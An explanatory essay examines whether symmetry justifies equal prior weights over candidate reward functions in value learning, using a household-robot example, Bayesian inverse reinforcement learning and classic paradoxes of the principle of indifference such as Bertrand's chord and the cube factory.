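# When symmetry between candidate reward functions justifies giving them equal weight

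## What is being weighted, and why would symmetry settle the weights?

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from their behaviour, choices or statements, so that a machine can act on it. Several accounts of a person's goals usually fit the same evidence, so a system that has to act before it can rule any of them out needs a way to weigh them. Equal weights are the obvious choice. They are usually defended by appeal to symmetry, on the grounds that nothing could justify favouring one candidate if the evidence supports them all equally. This argument dates from the early days of probability theory and has had critics since the nineteenth century.

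Take a household robot. For a month it has watched its owner carry old newspapers from the hall table to a crate by the back door. Tonight the crate is full, the owner is out, and the robot has to do something with the papers. Perhaps the owner regards them as rubbish. Perhaps the owner is saving them. Both accounts predict exactly the behaviour that the robot saw. Suppose it has three options, with these scores under each account:

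| Action | $R_1$: the owner wants the papers gone | $R_2$: the owner is saving the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Put the crate out for recycling | 10 | 0 |
| Start a second crate | 0 | 10 |
| Carry the crate down to the cellar | 6 | 6 |

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are reward functions, which are rules that assign a number to each situation or action to represent how good it is by someone's standards. They are candidates because the robot treats each as possibly the owner's own. A policy is a rule saying which action to take in each state. Here the task ends after one action, but most tasks run over many steps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions for those tasks. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ earns a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The return of a path is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t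 R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, where the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expected return of a policy is its average return over the paths it might produce, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected return.

### Why the prior decides

A learner that handles its uncertainty with probabilities starts from a prior, $P(R)$, the probability it gives each candidate before using the evidence at hand. It also needs a likelihood, $P(D\mid R)$, the probability of the observed behaviour $D$ if $R$ were the person's reward function. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the probability of each candidate in the light of the behaviour:

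$$P(R\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) applied this rule to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. The likelihood assumes a person who chooses well but not perfectly. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}$, where $Q^*$ is the expected return from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\alpha$ measures how reliably the person picks good actions. The paper uses an example to show why a single reward function is not enough. A person keeps returning to a state from which chance leads either back to that state or to one of two others, and a high reward at any of the three would explain the behaviour.

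More observation need not help. Skalse and colleagues model a source of data as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, no quantity of data from that source can separate the two. What this does to the posterior is easy to work out. Write Bayes' rule for $R_1$ and again for $R_2$, and divide one by the other. The denominators cancel. The likelihoods cancel too, because they are equal, and what remains is

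$$\frac{P(R_1\mid D)}{P(R_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}$$

The learner ends with the same odds between $R_1$ and $R_2$ that it began with. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, state the general version: once we condition on whatever the data can identify, the posterior over the rest is the same as the prior. The month of watching may well have raised the combined probability of $R_1$ and $R_2$ against a third account, in which the owner likes having newspapers in the hall, but it cannot have changed the odds between them.

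Sometimes the split is harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that a learner doesn't need to identify the true reward function if every remaining candidate leads to the same result in the application at hand. But our robot's choice depends on the split. If it gives $R_1$ probability $p$, recycling has an expected score of $10p$, the second crate $10(1-p)$, and the cellar 6. So it recycles when $p$ is above 0.6, starts a second crate when $p$ is below 0.4, and uses the cellar in between. Nothing the robot saw is evidence about $p$, so a designer who set the prior at 0.7 decided, perhaps without noticing, that it would recycle the newspapers.

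Explicit priors of this kind are used mostly in research systems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) starts from a prior over reward functions and approximates the posterior for tasks as large as Atari games played from raw pixels. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner uses its remaining uncertainty to choose which demonstrations to request next. Other work uses priors in assistance games, where a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. The robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) updates its probabilities over the person's possible goals after each thing the person does. The environment in *AssistanceZero* (2025) draws the goal from a predefined distribution over about $10^{400}$ possibilities, while most earlier experiments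 had around ten or fewer. For language models, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) scores partial chains of reasoning using a prior over reward hypotheses. The posterior average is too hard to compute exactly, so the method approximates it with a weighted sum over several reward models. Some papers, such as *Showing versus Doing* (2026), make the prior uniform.

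The standard way of training language models on human preferences fits one reward model rather than a distribution over reward functions. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model $r$ by maximum likelihood, assuming that the probability of preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ depends only on $r(y)-r(y')$. Developers then train the language model to score well on $r$ without drifting too far from where it started. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the fit unchanged, so the comparisons identify only differences in reward, and developers either normalise the scores or treat them as purely relative. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, object that this produces "a single, deterministic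 reward" with no room for uncertainty about what people prefer, and they put explicit priors on the factors that make up the reward.

An algorithm that returns a single reward function may still rely on a hidden prior. Ramachandran and Amir report that one such algorithm, an early IRL method by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, gives the same answer as picking the most probable candidate under a particular prior. Under that prior, most states have rewards close to zero. The result holds when the person acts optimally and the learner knows the whole policy.

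### Probabilities and weights

When $p = 0.5$, the expected scores are 5 for recycling, 5 for the second crate and 6 for the cellar, so the robot chooses the cellar. A different robot that is certain its reward function is $R_3 = 0.5R_1+0.5R_2$ gives the three actions the same scores and also chooses the cellar.

The agreement is no accident of the numbers. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy under a probability distribution over reward functions is the best policy for the average reward function. Their proof takes two lines. Fix a policy $\pi$ and a starting state $s$. The policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards of the various states, each state's weight being the discounted number of visits that the policy can expect to make to it. If $w(s,\pi)$ is the list of those weights, then

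$$E[\,w(s,\pi)\cdot R\,]=w(s,\pi)\cdot E[R]$$

because $w$ depends on the policy and the environment but not on which reward function is correct. Whatever maximises the left side maximises the right. It follows that any two distributions with the same average lead to the same behaviour. A robot divided equally between $2R_1-R_2$ and $2R_2-R_1$, two rather strange views of the owner, would carry the crate to the cellar as well.

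The argument can fail at the claim that $w$ does not depend on the correct reward function. The claim holds as long as the robot will learn nothing more about the owner's wishes, and in that case the uncertain robot and the robot with reward function $R_3$ behave identically. Suppose instead that the robot can phone the owner, and that doing so reduces the score by 1 point. The uncertain robot phones, because it expects to hear the truth and then score 10 whatever the answer is, for a net score of 9. The robot with reward function $R_3$ doesn't phone, because $R_3$ stays the same whatever the owner says. Its best action is still the cellar, which scores 6, and phoning first would reduce that to 5.

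Decision theorists call the difference the value of information:

$$E_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a E[R(a)\mid \text{answer}]\Big]-\max_a E[R(a)]$$

This is the expected score from choosing the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected score of the best action now. It is zero for the other robot and $10-6=4$ for the uncertain one, so a call by the uncertain robot is worth making if it lowers the score by less than 4.

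Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a language-model assistant around this quantity. The assistant lists hypotheses about what the user meant, gives each a weight, simulates possible answers to a question, and asks only if that is better than acting right away, given the burden of asking. On a benchmark of household tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of the users' preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an assistant that always asked. If it had averaged its hypotheses into one fixed reward function at the start, it would have had no reason to ask anything. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that they may have no trustworthy model of the priors. A language model's own probabilities could serve,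 but these often shift with typos and the length of the text, so the assistant instead has a language model judge how well each hypothesis fits the conversation.

A weight of one half can express different claims. It can express equal belief, meaning that the robot thinks each candidate is equally likely to be the owner's reward function and would change its mind on hearing from the owner. It can also express equal importance. Suppose two people share the house, and one wants the papers gone while the other is saving them. Then each reward function is correct for its own person, and the halves in $0.5R_1+0.5R_2$ express a judgement of fairness that learning more facts could not overturn. Or the equal weights may be a hedge by a designer who has no settled probabilities and wants the robot not to do badly whichever candidate is right.

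Believing two candidates equally likely can lead to different actions than hedging between them. Suppose the cellar scores 4 under both candidates instead of 6. A robot that believes in them equally and maximises its expected score will now avoid the cellar, since each of the other actions has an expected score of 5. A robot that tries to avoid the worst outcome will choose the cellar, since it never scores less than 4 and either of the others may score 0. Bajgar and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 100 small random grid worlds, deriving two policies from the same posterior. On a scale where 100 is the best achievable score under the true reward function, the policy built for the average case scored 112.1 on average across the posterior and 59.9 in its worst tenth, while the cautious policy scored 107.7 and 62.1. The cautious policy's gain in the worst tenth is no bigger than the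 standard errors, which run from 2 to 3 points, so the evidence that caution improves the worst cases is weaker than the evidence that it lowers the average.

All these sums also assume that a point under $R_1$ is worth a point under $R_2$, which nothing in the owner's behaviour has established.

### The principle of indifference

Symmetry arguments apply most directly to equal belief. Under the principle of indifference, alternatives that the evidence does not distinguish get equal probability. Laplace's *Essay on probabilities*, based on a 1795 lecture, defines probability by counting equally possible cases, meaning cases whose existence we are equally undecided about. Later writers called the idea the principle of insufficient reason until the economist John Maynard Keynes renamed it to avoid making it sound arbitrary, according to Weisberg's *Notes to Formal Epistemology* (2015).

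Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, made the principle of indifference stricter. He thought that having no known reason to prefer one alternative was too vague a condition, because any two alternatives differ somehow and someone has to judge that the differences are irrelevant. When we draw a ball from an urn of black and white ones, we normally assume that colour has no influence on which ball comes out. But if we are fishing with a magnet, and the black balls are iron and the white ones tin, colour is highly relevant. Keynes therefore required the relevant evidence to have the same form for each alternative, which means first judging what is relevant.

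We can define "the same form" exactly using transformation groups. A die can be rotated in 24 ways so that it fills the same space as before. Doing one of these rotations after another has the same effect as a single rotation in the set, and the set also contains a rotation that undoes each one. A set of reversible changes with these properties is a transformation group. A probability assignment $p$ is invariant under the group if $p(gx)=p(x)$ for every face $x$ and every rotation $g$, which means that turning the die doesn't change the probabilities. The orbit of a face is the set of faces that the rotations can carry it to. A rotation can carry the 1 to the place of any other face, so all six faces form one orbit. Invariance therefore makes their probabilities equal, so each is 1/6.

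A smaller symmetry group determines fewer of the weights. Suppose the die may be heavier at the bottom, so we treat only quarter turns about the vertical axis as making no difference. These turns carry the four side faces into each other and leave the top and bottom in place, so the sides form one orbit and the top and bottom each form their own. By invariance, the sides share a common probability $q$, but the probabilities $t$ and $b$ of the top and bottom are constrained only by $t+b+4q=1$. Symmetry makes the weights equal within each orbit, but the total weight of each orbit has to be determined some other way.

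In the robot's case, the relevant change is swapping $R_1$ and $R_2$. Swapping twice restores the original, so the swap and the option of changing nothing form a group of two, and the candidates form one orbit. A prior invariant under that group gives each candidate a probability of one half. This justifies equal belief only if swapping the candidates leaves all the relevant evidence unchanged. The likelihoods stay the same, since both candidates predict the same month of newspaper-carrying. But the robot's designers know more than the robot saw. They may know that few households save old newspapers, or that the recycling bin stands just outside the back door. Such facts favour $R_1$, and swapping the labels would make them favour $R_2$. Two reward functions that fit the observed behaviour equally well therefore don't warrant equal belief on grounds of symmetry unless the evidence as a whole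 is symmetrical between them.

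## Why does treating alternatives equally give conflicting answers?

Even when the evidence as a whole favours no alternative, equal weighting needs a list of alternatives, and different lists of the same possibilities give different probabilities. Suppose a bag holds one ball, and we know only that it is red, blue or green. Red gets a probability of 1/2 if we list the possibilities as red and not red, but 1/3 if we list them as red, blue and green. Giving "not red" more weight because it covers two colours assumes that the three colours are the proper units, but colours can be divided further. If we split red into $m$ shades and the other two colours into $k$ shades in total, red gets $m/(m+k)$, which can be any fraction between 0 and 1.

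The newspaper robot has the same problem. With two candidates at equal weight, it carried the crate to the cellar. Suppose a designer then splits $R_2$ into two candidates according to whether the owner is saving the papers to reread them or to wrap china for a house move. Both give the three actions the same scores as $R_2$ did. Equal weighting now reduces the weight of $R_1$ from 1/2 to 1/3, so recycling has an expected score of 3.3, the second crate 6.7 and the cellar 6. The robot starts a second crate, although it has learned nothing new about the owner. The designer changed its behaviour by describing one hypothesis in more detail.

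Keynes knew of this problem and tried to block it by restricting the principle of indifference. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) repeats one of his examples, a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. France gets 1/3 on that list, but it gets 1/2 if we merge the other two into the British Isles. Keynes forbade applying the principle to both lists when one comes from merging or splitting the other's entries. Some statisticians leave the level of detail to scientific judgement. The six faces of a die are an obvious place to stop splitting, but a continuous quantity has no such place. It has too many exact values to give each an equal positive probability, so we have to treat ranges of values equally instead, and someone has to decide which ranges count as equal.

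### The cube factory

Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, a chapter of his book *Laws and Symmetry*, imagines a factory that makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long. We know nothing else about the factory. If we treat all edge lengths from 0 to 2 cm as equally likely, the probability that a cube's edge is under 1 cm is 1/2. If we instead treat all face areas from 0 to 4 square centimetres as equally likely, the probability that a face is under 1 square centimetre is 1/4. If we do the same with volumes from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres, the probability that the volume is under 1 cubic centimetre is 1/8. But these three conditions pick out the same cubes, so we have given the same event three different probabilities.

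The formula for changing variables shows where the conflict comes from. Let $X$ have density $f_X$, meaning that the probability of a range is the area under $f_X$ over that range. Let $Y=g(X)$, where $g$ either always rises or always falls. Each small range of $X$ corresponds to a small range of $Y$ containing the same cubes, so the two ranges must have the same probability. It follows that

$$f_Y(y)=f_X\big(g^{-1}(y)\big)\,\left|\frac{d}{dy}g^{-1}(y)\right|$$

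The last factor corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the scale at each point. If the edge is uniform, its density is 1/2 everywhere from 0 to 2. For area, $g^{-1}(a)=\sqrt a$, whose derivative is $1/(2\sqrt a)$, so the density of the area is $1/(4\sqrt a)$. That density is far from flat. It is highest near zero and puts half the probability on the lowest quarter of the range. Running the formula the other way gives the density of the edge $\ell$ that each uniform assumption implies:

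| Quantity assumed uniform | Range | Implied density of the edge | Chance that the edge is under 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 0 to 2 | $1/2$ | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 | $\ell/2$ | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 | $3\ell^2/8$ | 1/8 |

More generally, if the edge raised to the power $c$ is uniform, the probability is $(1/2)^c$, so a suitable positive $c$ can give any probability strictly between 0 and 1. A uniform distribution stays uniform under a change of variable only if the correcting factor is constant, as when we switch from centimetres to inches.

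We could treat edge length as the natural quantity if we knew, for example, that the machinist sets the edge and the volume follows, but that would be information about the factory. Van Fraassen observes that the principle of indifference was supposed to make up for missing information, and that we no longer need it if someone has to tell us which quantity is uniform.

Norton adapts a puzzle by Richard von Mises into a case where we have no grounds for calling one quantity more natural than another. A glass holds wine and water, and we know only that the ratio of water to wine, $x$, lies between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water, $x'=1/x$, then also lies between 1/2 and 2. If $x$ is uniform, the chance that there is more water than wine is 2/3, because two thirds of the range lies above 1. If $x'$ is uniform, the chance is 1/3. Any reason for preferring $x$ becomes an equally good reason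 for preferring $x'$ if we swap the words "water" and "wine".

Norton concludes that neither ratio should be uniform. If exchanging the words makes no difference, the same density $p$ must describe both ratios, and the change-of-variables formula then requires

$$x\,p(x)=\frac1x\,p\!\left(\frac1x\right)$$

A constant density fails this test. The density $p(x)=1/(x\ln 4)$ passes, and so do infinitely many others, because we can choose $p$ freely for ratios above 1 and the equation then determines it for ratios below 1. The orbit of each $x$ under the exchange contains only $x$ and $1/x$. The symmetry therefore fixes the chance of more water than wine at 1/2, but it does not fix the chance that there is over one and a half times as much water as wine.

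### Bertrand's random chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the most famous of these puzzles in the 1880s to argue against applying the principle of indifference to infinitely many possibilities. It starts with an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. If a chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle, is drawn at random, how likely is it to be longer than the triangle's sides?

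Let the circle have radius $r$. A chord at distance $d$ from the centre has length $2\sqrt{r^2-d^2}$, by Pythagoras, and each side of the triangle has length $r\sqrt3$. So the chord is longer than a side when $4(r^2-d^2)>3r^2$, which simplifies to $d<r/2$. The question is therefore how probable it is that a random chord passes within half a radius of the centre.

Suppose we pick a direction for the chord and then slide the chord along the radius perpendicular to it. If every position on the radius is equally likely, $d$ is uniform between 0 and $r$, so it is below $r/2$ half the time and the answer is 1/2.

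Suppose instead that we pick the chord's two endpoints on the circle. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first endpoint. The three corners cut the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its second endpoint lands on the arc opposite the first. If all positions on the circle are equally likely, the answer is 1/3.

We can also pick a chord by its midpoint, since every point inside the circle except the centre is the midpoint of exactly one chord. The chord is long when its midpoint lies in the inner circle of radius $r/2$, which has a quarter of the area of the large one. If equal areas are equally likely, the answer is 1/4.

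The three methods give different distributions for the distance $d$, just as edge, area and volume gave different distributions for cubes. For a number $t$ between 0 and 1, the chance that $d$ is less than $tr$ is $t$ when we slide along a radius, $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin t$ when we pick endpoints, and $t^2$ when we pick midpoints. Setting $t=1/2$ gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

### One question or several?

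Bertrand called his question ill-posed. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel (2007) points out that this could mean two things. The question could be definite but have no unique answer, like a pair of simultaneous equations with infinitely many solutions, or it could be too vague or ambiguous to be a single question. Only a definite question without a unique answer would refute the principle of indifference, which is supposed to supply a unique answer. Defenders of the principle must therefore either split Bertrand's question into several clear ones, which Shackel calls the Distinction strategy, or show that it is a single clear question with one right answer, which he calls the Well-posing strategy.

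Louis Marinoff followed the Distinction strategy in 1994. He objected that Bertrand never specified how to generate the chord. The procedure could start on the circle, outside it or inside it, and each choice makes the problem a different question. Marinoff distinguished seven versions and accepted that there might be infinitely many. Once we fix the procedure, the principle gives one answer, and the answers for different procedures don't contradict each other because they answer different questions.

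Shackel doubts that we may refuse to answer the general question. He thinks that there is such a thing as random choice in general, and that Bertrand was asking about it. This makes Bertrand's question different from asking what Fred weighs with no particular Fred in mind, which has no answer because Freds in general don't weigh anything. We don't know how the chord will be drawn, and the principle of indifference was meant to handle ignorance. Shackel also discusses van Fraassen's complaint that a person who already knows the method of random choice has little need of the principle. He grants that Marinoff can partly answer this, since assuming a uniform distribution over endpoints, say, is itself a use of the principle.

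Suppose the question is ambiguous between procedures, and we don't know which one was used. Shackel considers whether we should then be indifferent between the procedures too, which he calls meta-indifference. If we give Bertrand's three methods equal weight, the chance of a long chord is the average of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which is 13/36, or about 0.361. But two of those methods locate the chord by its midpoint, one along a radius and one over the whole disc. If we first divide the weight equally between using endpoints and using midpoints, and then divide the midpoint share between its two versions, we get 17/48, or about 0.354. As with the red ball, the answer depends on how we divide the alternatives. Shackel's own version of the argument covers all the probability distributions on the set of chords. Nobody has a natural measure of equal portions of those distributions either, so he concludes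 that the paradox recurs one level up and leads to a regress.

A defender of Marinoff can reply that there is no probability of a long chord in general. Every chord that anyone draws comes from some procedure. If averaging over procedures gives no stable number, that only confirms that no such probability exists, and a principle can't be faulted for failing to calculate something that doesn't exist. Shackel considers the same failure a defect of the principle, but he concedes that at this point the matter is "finely balanced". The defender's reply seems to me to protect the principle, but the principle then loses its usefulness for setting priors. A robot that has no information about how its owner came to have one goal and not another is like someone who was never told the procedure, and on Marinoff's view its designer has not yet asked a question that indifference can answer.

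The main proponent of the Well-posing strategy is the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who argued that the answer must be 1/2 because Bertrand did not specify the circle's size or position. Shackel thinks Jaynes solved a narrower problem than Bertrand's. Shackel admits he cannot prove the strategy hopeless, but sees no reason to expect it to work, since a set of chords, unlike a region of the plane, has no natural measure of size. We can only measure the set by matching chords with points, and there are infinitely many ways to do that.

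Shackel does try to eliminate one of the three answers, the 1/4 given by the midpoint method. That method matches every diameter with a single point, the centre, so it gives the whole set of diameters a probability of zero. Shackel objects because the diameters together sweep out the entire disc. But this objection would count equally against 1/2 and 1/3, because the methods that produce them also give the diameters a probability of zero. If we slide along a radius, $d$ would have to be exactly 0, and if we pick endpoints, the second would have to fall exactly opposite the first.

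### Too many symmetries for a probability

Norton thinks the mistake is to represent complete ignorance by probabilities, and he doesn't blame the wording of the puzzles or the principle of indifference. The less we know, the more ways there are to redescribe a problem without changing anything we know about it. Each redescription places a condition on our probabilities, and when we know little enough, the conditions contradict one another.

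Norton's proof concerns a quantity $x$ known only to lie between 0 and 1. We could equally well describe it by $1-x$, which has the same range and gives back $x$ when the formula is applied twice. Norton argues that if we are completely ignorant, the same probability distribution should describe both. But $1-\sqrt{2x-x^2}$ also has the same range and gives back $x$ when applied twice, so that distribution should describe it too.

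Now take the event that $x$ is below 1/2. Both formulas turn small numbers into large ones, so this is the same event as $1-x$ being above 1/2, and the same event as $1-\sqrt{2x-x^2}$ being above about 0.134. Since all three quantities share one distribution,

$$P(x<0.5)=P(x>0.5)=P(x>0.134)$$

The last two can be equal only if $x$ has no chance of falling between 0.134 and 0.5. Starting from numbers other than 1/2 rules out other intervals in the same way, and together these intervals cover everything between 0 and 1. The total probability would then be zero, but it must be 1. No distribution can therefore satisfy both formulas, although each can be satisfied on its own.

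Norton's alternative is a state of belief that assigns the same value, $I$, to every claim that might be true or false. If we know nothing about the man's country, then France, Ireland, Great Britain and the British Isles all get $I$. Merging two countries does not change the value, so the choice of list no longer matters. Probabilities cannot work this way, because the probability of the British Isles has to be the sum of the probabilities of its parts. But as Norton acknowledges, the values in such a state do not add like probabilities and cannot be updated by Bayes' rule. A learner in that state could not calculate an expected score for the cellar, and its beliefs would not change after a month of watching newspapers.

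Norton concludes that if we do use probabilities, we should make them equal only when we know enough to identify the right partition, that is, the right way to divide up the possibilities. Such a prior expresses partial ignorance at best. He adds that with dice and darts, the physical symmetry of the set-up is a more reliable guide to probabilities than our lack of information about it.

### Was the evidence ever balanced?

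The philosopher Roger White tried to keep both the principle and the probabilities. Novack (2010), in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, sets out White's argument with a factory that makes squares with sides up to 2 inches long. We seem to have no more reason to expect a side under 1 inch than a side over 1 inch, and no more reason to expect an area under 1 square inch than an area between 1 and 2. A side under 1 inch and an area under 1 square inch are the same thing. So if evidential balance carries over from one comparison to the next, a side over 1 inch is in balance with an area between 1 and 2. But a side over 1 inch allows any area from 1 to 4, so we plainly have more reason to expect that than to expect an area between 1 and 2.

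White infers that at least one of the two original balances was only apparent. If so, applying the principle to both lengths and areas was unjustified, and the contradiction does not arise. But his argument does not show which balance is false, so it does not help us choose a prior.

Novack also wants to save the principle, but he finds White's way of doing it unbelievable. If the evidence weren't balanced in one of the comparisons, it would have to favour some size for the square, even though by stipulation we know nothing that bears on its size. Novack therefore accepts that the evidence is balanced in both comparisons and denies that balance is transitive, so evidence can be balanced between A and B and between B and C without being balanced between A and C. He borrows an example in which a witness glimpses a getaway car and the police show her colour swatches in pairs. She can't tell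 swatch 1 from swatch 2, or 2 from 3, and has no more reason to pick one of a pair than the other. But swatch 1 looks quite different to her from swatch 1,000 and is clearly the better match.

A critic could say that the squares don't form a gradual series like the swatches, and Novack accepts that the example alone is not enough, so he gives another. It concerns what Bertrand Russell was wearing the day he turned forty. We can reasonably suspend judgement about whether he had a blue sweater on, and do the same for a red sweater. We can also suspend judgement on whether he wore a blue top, although that is a broader claim than that he wore a blue sweater. If suspending judgement on two claims is a way of favouring neither, then we are sometimes free not to favour the broader one.

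This defence works because Novack's version of the principle is weak. It forbids us to favour one alternative when our reasons are balanced, but it doesn't require us to give the alternatives equal probabilities, and Novack rejects the general requirement that beliefs obey the probability calculus. Someone who assigns probabilities can't use the Russell example, because they must treat a blue top as at least as probable as a blue sweater. The defence therefore doesn't give a Bayesian learner the value it needs for $P(R)$.

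### A consistent principle that leaves the answer open

*The Principles of Probability* (Swanson, 2024) keeps probabilities but does not expect the principle of indifference to always determine them. The book builds a formal logic in which probability is a relation between a set of premises and a conclusion, and it states the principle of indifference as a rule about renaming. Permuting the symbols that name particular things, throughout the premises and the conclusion, must leave the probability unchanged. So when the permutation turns the premises into an equivalent set, the original and renamed conclusions must be equally probable given the same information.

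How much this principle restricts the distribution depends on the problem. If we know only that a point lies somewhere on a rod, the two ends are interchangeable, so the distribution must stay the same when we flip the rod over. It need not be uniform, because the middle of the rod differs from a point near an end. If we know only that the point lies on the circumference of a circle, the distribution must be uniform, because only the uniform distribution stays the same under every rotation. If we know only that a number lies between 0 and 1, Swanson finds that the principle does not restrict its distribution at all.

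For Bertrand's chord, the principle requires only that rotating the circle leave the probabilities unchanged. Swanson proves that for every number $p$ from 0 to 1, some assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle and gives a long chord probability $p$. The principle therefore permits all three of Bertrand's answers, which seemed paradoxical only to people who expected it to pick one.

A rotation can carry a chord to any other chord at the same distance $d$ from the centre, but never to one at a different distance, so each orbit consists of all the chords at one distance. As with the quarter turns of the die, invariance does not determine how weight is divided between orbits. Bertrand's question is entirely about that division, since it asks for the probability that $d$ is less than $r/2$.

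Swanson's treatment of definitions also bears on Norton's proof. The principle leaves open the distribution of a number $c$ between 0 and 1. But if we define $d=1-c$, the principle requires the distribution of $c$ to be symmetric about 1/2. According to Swanson, this is because the definition changes the problem. The premises now describe two numbers, each equal to 1 minus the other, and we can't tell from them which one we started with. If we instead define $d$ by a formula that swaps the range from 0 to 1/3 with the range from 1/3 to 1, the principle gives $c$ an even chance of being below 1/3.

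On this account, each of Norton's two formulas becomes a symmetry only when we add a new name to the problem and lose track of which name came first. Norton could answer that a truly ignorant person has no original description to keep track of, but designers who write down a prior over reward functions always start from some description and know which one it is. Under Swanson's version of the principle, they may not treat a redescription as a symmetry merely because it has the same range and applying it twice gives back the original. A single answer to the chord problem would require a further reason to connect chords at different distances from the centre. Jaynes believed he had found one in the freedom to move and resize the circle.

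## Can Jaynes's invariance method pick out one prior?

Jaynes agreed with the critics that our sense of which events are equally likely is unreliable, since it had led to three answers to Bertrand's question. He proposed comparing whole problems instead. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) stated that consistency requires us to assign the same probabilities in two problems if we know the same things in both.

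The rule can settle a problem because of what the problem's statement leaves out. A question about poker hands doesn't specify the order of the cards before the shuffle, so if it has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on the order. Each of the 52! (about $8\times10^{67}$) ways to rearrange the pack turns the problem into an equivalent one. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, points out that requiring the same answer under all these rearrangements leads to the calculation card players already do, in which every deal is equally likely.

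The method starts with a transformation equation, which relates two descriptions of one situation and holds whether or not the problem has any symmetry. It then adds a symmetry equation, which requires the same function to be the answer under both descriptions because they pose equivalent problems. In Norton's treatment of wine and water, the transformation equation was the change-of-variables formula, and the symmetry equation was the requirement that both ratios have the same density.

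### From three answers to one

Jaynes restated Bertrand's question with a long straw tossed at random onto a circle on the floor. Given that the straw crosses the circle, how likely is the chord it forms to be longer than a side of the triangle? Let the circle have radius $R$, and let $(r,\theta)$ be the distance and direction of the chord's midpoint from the centre. We want $f(r,\theta)$, the midpoint's probability density per unit area.

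The first transformation is rotation. Two observers watch the same straws while facing in directions that differ by an angle $\alpha$. If the first uses the density $f$ and the second uses $g$, the transformation equation is $f(r,\theta)=g(r,\theta-\alpha)$, because they are describing the same midpoints. The question doesn't specify which way an observer faces, so both have the same information, which gives the symmetry equation $f=g$. Together the equations give $f(r,\theta)=f(r,\theta-\alpha)$ for every $\alpha$, so $f$ depends only on $r$. All three of Bertrand's solutions satisfy this condition, and Swanson would stop here.

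Jaynes went on to the size of the circle. Draw a smaller circle of radius $aR$ around the same centre. A straw that crosses both circles makes a chord in each, and the two chords have the same midpoint. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a chord of the large circle has its midpoint within $tR$ of the centre. Among the straws that also cross the small circle, the fraction with midpoints within $t\cdot aR$ of the centre is $F(at)/F(a)$, by the usual rule for conditional probability. But Bertrand did not say how big the circle is, so the small circle poses the same problem as the large one, and the fraction must also equal $F(t)$. Hence

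$$F(at)=F(a)\,F(t)$$

The continuous solutions that rise from 0 to 1 are the powers $F(t)=t^q$ with $q>0$. Spreading the probability at each distance evenly around the circle turns this into the density that Jaynes obtained from a differential equation:

$$f(r)=\frac{q\,r^{q-2}}{2\pi R^q}$$

The probability of a long chord is now $(1/2)^q$, which can still be anything between 0 and 1. Sliding the chord along a radius gives $q=1$, and picking midpoints by area gives $q=2$. Picking endpoints gives $F(t)=\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin t$, which isn't a power of $t$, so Jaynes rejected it. With this method, the probability of a long chord depends on the circle's size. If the endpoints are uniform on the large circle, a third of its chords are long, but among the straws that also cross a circle half as wide, about 48% make a chord that is long for the small circle.

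The last step moves the circle. Take a second circle of the same radius with its centre a distance $b$ away, and measure $\theta$ from the direction of the move. The straw lies at right angles to the line from the first centre to the chord's midpoint. Moving the centre by $b$ shifts it by $b\cos\theta$ along that line, so the new chord's midpoint is at a distance of $|r-b\cos\theta|$ from the new centre. Now consider any set of straws that cross both circles, and let $\Gamma$ be the region that their midpoints occupy in the first circle. Since Bertrand didn't say where the circle is, the same formula for $f$ must hold for both circles, and both must give this set of straws the same probability. After we cancel the constants, this requires

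$$\int_\Gamma \Big(r^{\,q-1}-|r-b\cos\theta|^{\,q-1}\Big)\,dr\,d\theta=0$$

This holds for every region $\Gamma$ only if $q=1$, which makes both powers equal 1. The density is then $f(r)=1/(2\pi Rr)$, so every distance from the centre is equally likely and the probability of a long chord is 1/2.

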